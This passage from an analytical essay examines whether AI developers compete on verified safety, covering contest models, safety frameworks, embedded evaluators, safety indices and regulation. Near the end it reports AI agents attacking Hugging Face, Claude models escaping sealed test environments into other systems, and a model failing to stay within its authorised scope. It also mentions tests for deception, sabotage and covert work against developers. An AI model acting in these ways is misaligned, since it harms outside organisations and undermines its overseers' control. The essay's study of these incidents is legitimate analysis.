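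| Minimum for the downstream company | Upstream company adds | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum. If the minimum is below 0.375, the upstream company would lose more revenue by adding nothing than it would save. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies also renegotiate how they share revenue, and a minimum of 0.49 again reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

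A harmful minimum provably exists for any division of revenue in which both companies receive a share. The proof covers one upstream and one downstream company, with costs that rise as in the example and a minimum that applies only to the downstream company. If both companies stay in the market, a minimum can backfire only if it is below the level of safety they would have reached without regulation.

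Standards for both companies can solve the problem. If the upstream company has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the downstream company 1, final safety rises from 0.5 to 1, and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to invest more from the start, but neither could rely on the other to do so until the standards made their promises credible.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. How the downstream company responds seems particularly important. In Laufer and colleagues' model without regulation, that company adds 0.25 to safety regardless of how safe the product is when it receives it, so a cut upstream lowers total safety. In Tsoy's model, firms make up for any cut until total safety reaches the level they prefer, so a required minimum below that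 level has no effect. A regulator that doesn't know how downstream companies will respond can reduce the risk of backfiring by testing both the underlying AI model and the finished product.

### Choosing the rules of the reward

These models, together with the contest theory described earlier, help with four decisions that a buyer or regulator has to make.

One design choice is whether to use a pass mark or a ranking. In the example with developers A and B, a pass mark supports investment by both developers at costs too high for a ranking to do so. But Bornstein and colleagues' model predicts that developers facing only a pass mark will do the minimum. Their auction uses a pass mark for permission to sell and a ranking for the extra reward. This makes sense if tests can distinguish among good systems. If tests can only separate careful developers from negligent ones, the ranking adds little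 incentive, and a pass mark alone is the better choice.

A regulator or buyer must also decide whether to offer one prize or several. Suppose the health service replaces its single contract worth 100 with a separate contract worth 60 for each developer that passes. If careful systems pass 80 per cent of the time and careless ones 20 per cent, and both developers invest, the health service expects to pay 96 under either scheme. With separate contracts, investing raises each developer's expected revenue by 0.6 × 60 = 36, the same as under the single contract when its rival invests.

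The difference appears when investing costs more than 36. At a cost of 45, one developer still invests to win the single contract, but neither invests for the smaller, separate contracts. But separate contracts remove the reason to keep safety methods secret, because A loses nothing if B also passes. A buyer should therefore prefer several contracts if it wants developers to pool research, and a single contract if it needs just one safe system and investing is expensive.

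Drugov and colleagues' work suggests that several prizes suit research that depends on rare breakthroughs. Bornstein and colleagues reward half of the systems that pass because paying for all of them would cost too much, but they don't show that half is the best share. Random pairing may also leave the second-safest developer without a reward if it is paired with the safest. To avoid this, they suggest giving each developer a fraction of the reward based on its rank.

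The regulator must also decide whether to raise the standard over time. Bornstein and colleagues point out that today's minimum may be inadequate for more capable systems, and their auction can run repeatedly. None of these models shows how quickly to raise the standard, but raising it in response to the best recent result could discourage progress. Suppose A can spend 6 to increase its expected reward by 8. It won't if success would lead the regulator to set a stricter standard that costs A another 3 next year. The regulator can avoid this problem by setting a timetable in advance.

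Raising the minimum gradually is also risky if it applies only to downstream companies. In Laufer and colleagues' model with the numbers above, a slowly rising minimum has no effect until it reaches 0.375, when safety drops from 0.5 to 0.375. Safety doesn't exceed its original level until the minimum passes 0.5. Their model therefore supports starting with a meaningful standard for both companies. In Tsoy's model, a gradual increase doesn't cause this kind of drop.

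Finally, the rules must cover what happens if nobody passes. In Bornstein and colleagues' model, developers know exactly what passing costs, so those that couldn't profit from it never enter. But with imperfect tests, careful developers can all fail by bad luck. The example with A and B supports withholding the prize, as long as A and B believe the threat. A health service can make the threat more believable by keeping its existing system in working order.

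A regulator can let developers who fail try again in a later auction, as Bornstein and colleagues propose. It should limit the number of attempts. If nobody enters, another auction with the same standard won't help, so the regulator has to increase the reward, subsidise safety research or accept that nobody can yet profitably build a system that meets the standard.

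## Have AI developers competed on verified safety so far?

In the models, a developer invests more in safety when it is rewarded for being safer. Several kinds of event would suggest that AI companies are doing this. A company might match a rival's safety measure because the measure was attracting customers or staff. It might spend more on safety when the reward for safety rises. Hospitals, businesses and governments might move their contracts to the developer that an outside body had found safer.

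Companies also copy each other when a government asks them to or when an accident frightens them, so some of these events could have happened without competition. A company that copies a promise also may not keep it.

### Safety frameworks spread, then weaken

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In such a policy, usually called a safety framework, a company lists dangerous abilities that its future models might have and the precautions it will take if they do. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. In a statement about the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic called its policy the first of its kind and welcomed commitments from more than 16 companies to follow safety and security plans.

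This sequence fits Amodei's account of a race to the top, but a simpler explanation is that the British and South Korean governments asked companies to publish frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do so. OpenAI's framework is better evidence of competition, because OpenAI published it five months before that summit.

The frameworks later became weaker. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

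Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, it rewrote its policy and dropped that pledge for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached certain red lines. The institute, a non-profit, campaigned for a pause in 2023, so it isn't neutral about such pledges, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents confirm the finding for those two companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the finding as a sign that voluntary safeguards are eroding before governments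 have built a lasting alternative.

Both companies' policies now let them relax some precautions if their rivals are careless, as one would expect if they were mainly worried about falling behind. In a contest on verified safety, a careless rival would instead give a developer more reason to invest in safety. In the earlier pass-mark example, investing was worth 54 to a developer with a careless rival and only 36 to one with a careful rival.

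Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. But if customers had been paying much for its pledge, dropping it would have cost Anthropic revenue, and the company evidently thought it could afford the loss.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

The clearest example of one company matching another began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that it was a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

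Six days later, Anthropic named its first evaluator: Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 researchers signed a letter the same day asking for evaluators that have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that condition because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

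Anthropic also pays for Accenture's work, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat paid their auditors. AFP reports that in the long term Anthropic wants the money to come from a common pool or from governments.

The companies and their evaluators then argued about what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised that evaluators could release key findings "without editorial control". But according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

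Ten days later, Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly question the redactions. According to AFP, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, doubt METR's independence because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or invest in it. METR says AI companies and their executives don't fund it.

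OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms of these agreements, and the next table compares them with Anthropic's agreements with METR and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
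| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI must confirm what staff say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
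| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has roughly kept its promise with one evaluator, but its other partnerships are more limited. OpenAI has delivered less. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

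Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that evaluators also can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to its employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired accused it of retreating from Altman's promise. They are in dispute with the company, but the published terms support their complaint.

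OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of its terms do protect the evaluators. For example, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Altman's quick reply may have been competition on safety, but both companies were also under pressure after the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI itself links the evaluations to its commitments under a White House accord. The later bargaining is easier to connect to the models. Under a ranking rule, developers earn more when the judge is less precise, so they have a reason to agree to outside checks and then limit them. Protecting trade secrets is another reason to limit the checks, and outsiders can't easily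 tell which matters more.

### What published reports leave out

A company can publish a lot about its safety work without showing that its systems are safe. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, though METR did not show that the risk was high. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review seems to have at least changed the document.

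A second investigation examined whether Anthropic had reached a threshold it had set for itself. The company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. In August 2026, it said its models hadn't reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and interviewing staff. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

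According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the report that Anthropic had apparently crossed its threshold. But METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the threshold of 2 is near the middle of that range. The estimate is also for October, while Anthropic's claim dates from August. Any pass mark is hard to apply when the measurement is noisy and the result is close.

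Other people can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent from the public version. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also explained that this investigation was separate from the embedded evaluations. He promised a further report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy, which leaves Anthropic to decide what follows from any verdict METR publishes.

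OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack far less time than Anthropic gave METR. The investigators, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit, spent six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A ranking of the two companies based on these investigations would have partly reflected the investigators' working conditions.

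### Two rankings of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closest to a public contest between AI companies on safety. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers. The institute says it wants to create reputational pressure, because competition may otherwise reward profit over safety.

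| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic received the highest grade of the six companies, a C, and the other five received a D+ or lower, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. The leaders' grades have risen slightly since, but the institute has changed its indicators between editions, so a small rise is weak evidence that safety has improved.

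Under a ranking rule, Anthropic would have won the prize in every edition in the table except possibly Winter 2025, when it tied with OpenAI for the top grade. No company would have won under a pass-mark rule that required an overall grade of B. Anthropic's best grade in July 2026 was a B+ for information sharing. Its grade for existential safety, which covers the danger that advanced AI could escape human control, was a D+, and no company did better.

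Companies seem to have revealed more because they were ranked. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the Winter 2025 edition. But four of the highest-ranked companies have also weakened their pledges to pause, so any pressure from the index to keep those pledges wasn't enough.

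Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. It gives companies up to 100 points for publishing information on topics such as their training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the average company revealed new information on about 17 of the index's indicators. This is fairly good evidence that a ranking can change what companies publish. The average had fallen to about 40 by December 2025, but the researchers had changed many indicators, so the editions are hard to compare. IBM scored 95 that year and xAI scored 14.

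Neither index tests whether one company's systems are safer than another's. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the institute's scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. A company that thoroughly documented a dangerous system could get full marks on the Stanford index. A buyer that treated either score as a verified safety result would be rewarding good documentation and practices, which might not make a system safer.

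### Which verdicts have consequences

A developer has little reason to care about an outside body's verdict if nobody acts on it. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). These commitments are voluntary, and a company that receives a damning audit loses nothing under the accord itself. Gan also objects that the accord doesn't limit speed.

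SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow that framework. But each developer writes its own framework, so the law gives it a reason to promise little. thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for this law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

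Two other Californian bills introduced in 2025 deal more directly with verification. In its original form, SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and would reward every developer that passed with a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would restrict their conflicts of interest.

The European Union has stronger powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, require developers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can therefore lose a lot by breaking the rules, but it earns nothing extra by being safer than the rules require. The models of pass marks predict that developers in this position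 will do only what is required, plus a margin for errors in the check.

Courts can punish developers after something has gone wrong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The threat of such a lawsuit can make a developer more careful even without a safety prize, if the developer expects the courts to act.

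In the second part of his essay, Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies can hand AI research over to AI. He wants the law to add to existing liability, so that complying with it wouldn't by itself shield a company from lawsuits. The blogger thezvi supports much of this but doubts that anyone can define risk report requirements that a determined company couldn't game.

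### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up sales and perhaps some of its lead, so it appears to have put safety ahead of speed.

The decision isn't good evidence of a reward for safety, though. OpenAI ran the tests itself, so no outside body had compared the model with a rival's, and no buyer or regulator is known to have offered anything in return for the delay. The timing suggests that OpenAI had a stronger motive to avoid another incident. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, and a further incident would have exposed the company to lawsuits, new regulation and more damage to its reputation.

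OpenAI may also have thought the model too dangerous to release. Fear of losses would have led to the same decision, as would worry about how customers would react to a model that exceeded its instructions. Someone with access to the company's internal discussions might be able to tell these motives apart. The decision would count as a response to a safety prize if OpenAI had expected that a better result from an outside check would bring it contracts.

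### What companies spend and what buyers choose

If developers were competing on safety, their safety budgets should respond to the size of the reward. The leading companies don't publish budgets that would let outsiders check this. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and reducing risks, and that it has often given up revenue for its mission, but he gives no figure for either.

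Anthropic and Accenture have each said they expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or $200 million a year. These are forecasts, and part of the money will build up Accenture's own business. The plans also followed a public promise, and no buyer had increased its reward for safety. Tom's Guide cites a film's estimate that fewer than 200 people work specifically on AI safety, compared with more than 20,000 working towards AGI. Such counts depend heavily on who qualifies as a safety researcher. The same problem lets developers relabel ordinary engineering as safety work under a spending rule.

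Developers can also promise resources for safety and not deliver them. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. The company disbanded the team the following May, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that much. Outsiders had no way to check how much computing power the team was getting while it was at work.

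There is even less information about demand. Anthropic has done well commercially, and some of its customers probably trust it more than its rivals, but it's unclear from its revenue whether customers chose Claude because an outside check found it safer or because it writes better code. To find out, researchers would need to know how buyers scored competing offers, or how sales changed after an evaluator published a good or bad report. Neither companies nor buyers routinely release that information.

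In February 2026, the US Department of Defense moved to bar Anthropic from its supply chain and made an agreement with OpenAI, after a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about how a customer could use a system, and nobody had compared the safety of the two companies' models. But it shows that a large buyer may punish a developer for restrictions the developer considers part of being responsible.

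### Has commercial pressure already made AI safer?

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has already improved safety, even without a formal prize. Companies rushing to release new models need them to behave well, so they have a reason to build better tools for finding and correcting bad behaviour. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor developed at Anthropic. It puts a model through realistic conversations designed to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other faults, and a second model scores the results.

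Misalignment scores from the testing tool Petri fell sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made progress, but xAI did not. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says Petri gave his team a measure it could steadily improve on. Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought societies discover what is safe mostly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this view, developers who stopped building would also stop learning what is safe.

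Competition plausibly reduces faults that customers notice. A company that sells a customer-service system loses business if the system insults people, and insults are easy to test for. But the falling scores don't prove that competition caused the improvement, because researchers who cared about safety might have made the same progress without it. A team working to improve its score on one test may also neglect what the test leaves out, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict.

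Events later in 2026 showed how weak such evidence is. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from tests about how models behave outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as researchers move from single models to groups of agents. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, but the companies have otherwise published few direct comparisons that might show whose systems fail less often.

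It is especially hard for a buyer to reward a developer for preventing rare failures. Suppose B's system does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, and A has reduced this to once in 100,000. The health service gives each system 1,000 tasks and chooses the one with fewer disasters, or tosses a coin if they tie. About 90 per cent of the time it sees no disasters from either system, so A wins only 54 per cent of the time even though its system is ten times safer. Over 10 million tasks in hospitals, B's system would cause about 1,000 disasters and A's about 100.

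Now suppose the systems differ only in how often they show a minor fault, such as giving a confusing answer. A's system does this in 4 per cent of tasks and B's in 5 per cent. The same test picks A 86 per cent of the time. A developer competing for the contract therefore gains far more by slightly reducing a common minor fault than by preventing nine in ten disasters.

Tools like Petri can help because they provoke bad behaviour instead of waiting for it to appear. If an auditor could create conditions in which B's disaster happened once in 100 tasks and A's once in 1,000, the same number of tasks would lead the health service to choose A about 99.9 per cent of the time. But the auditor would have to know which conditions to create, and the models would have to behave as they do when nobody is testing them.
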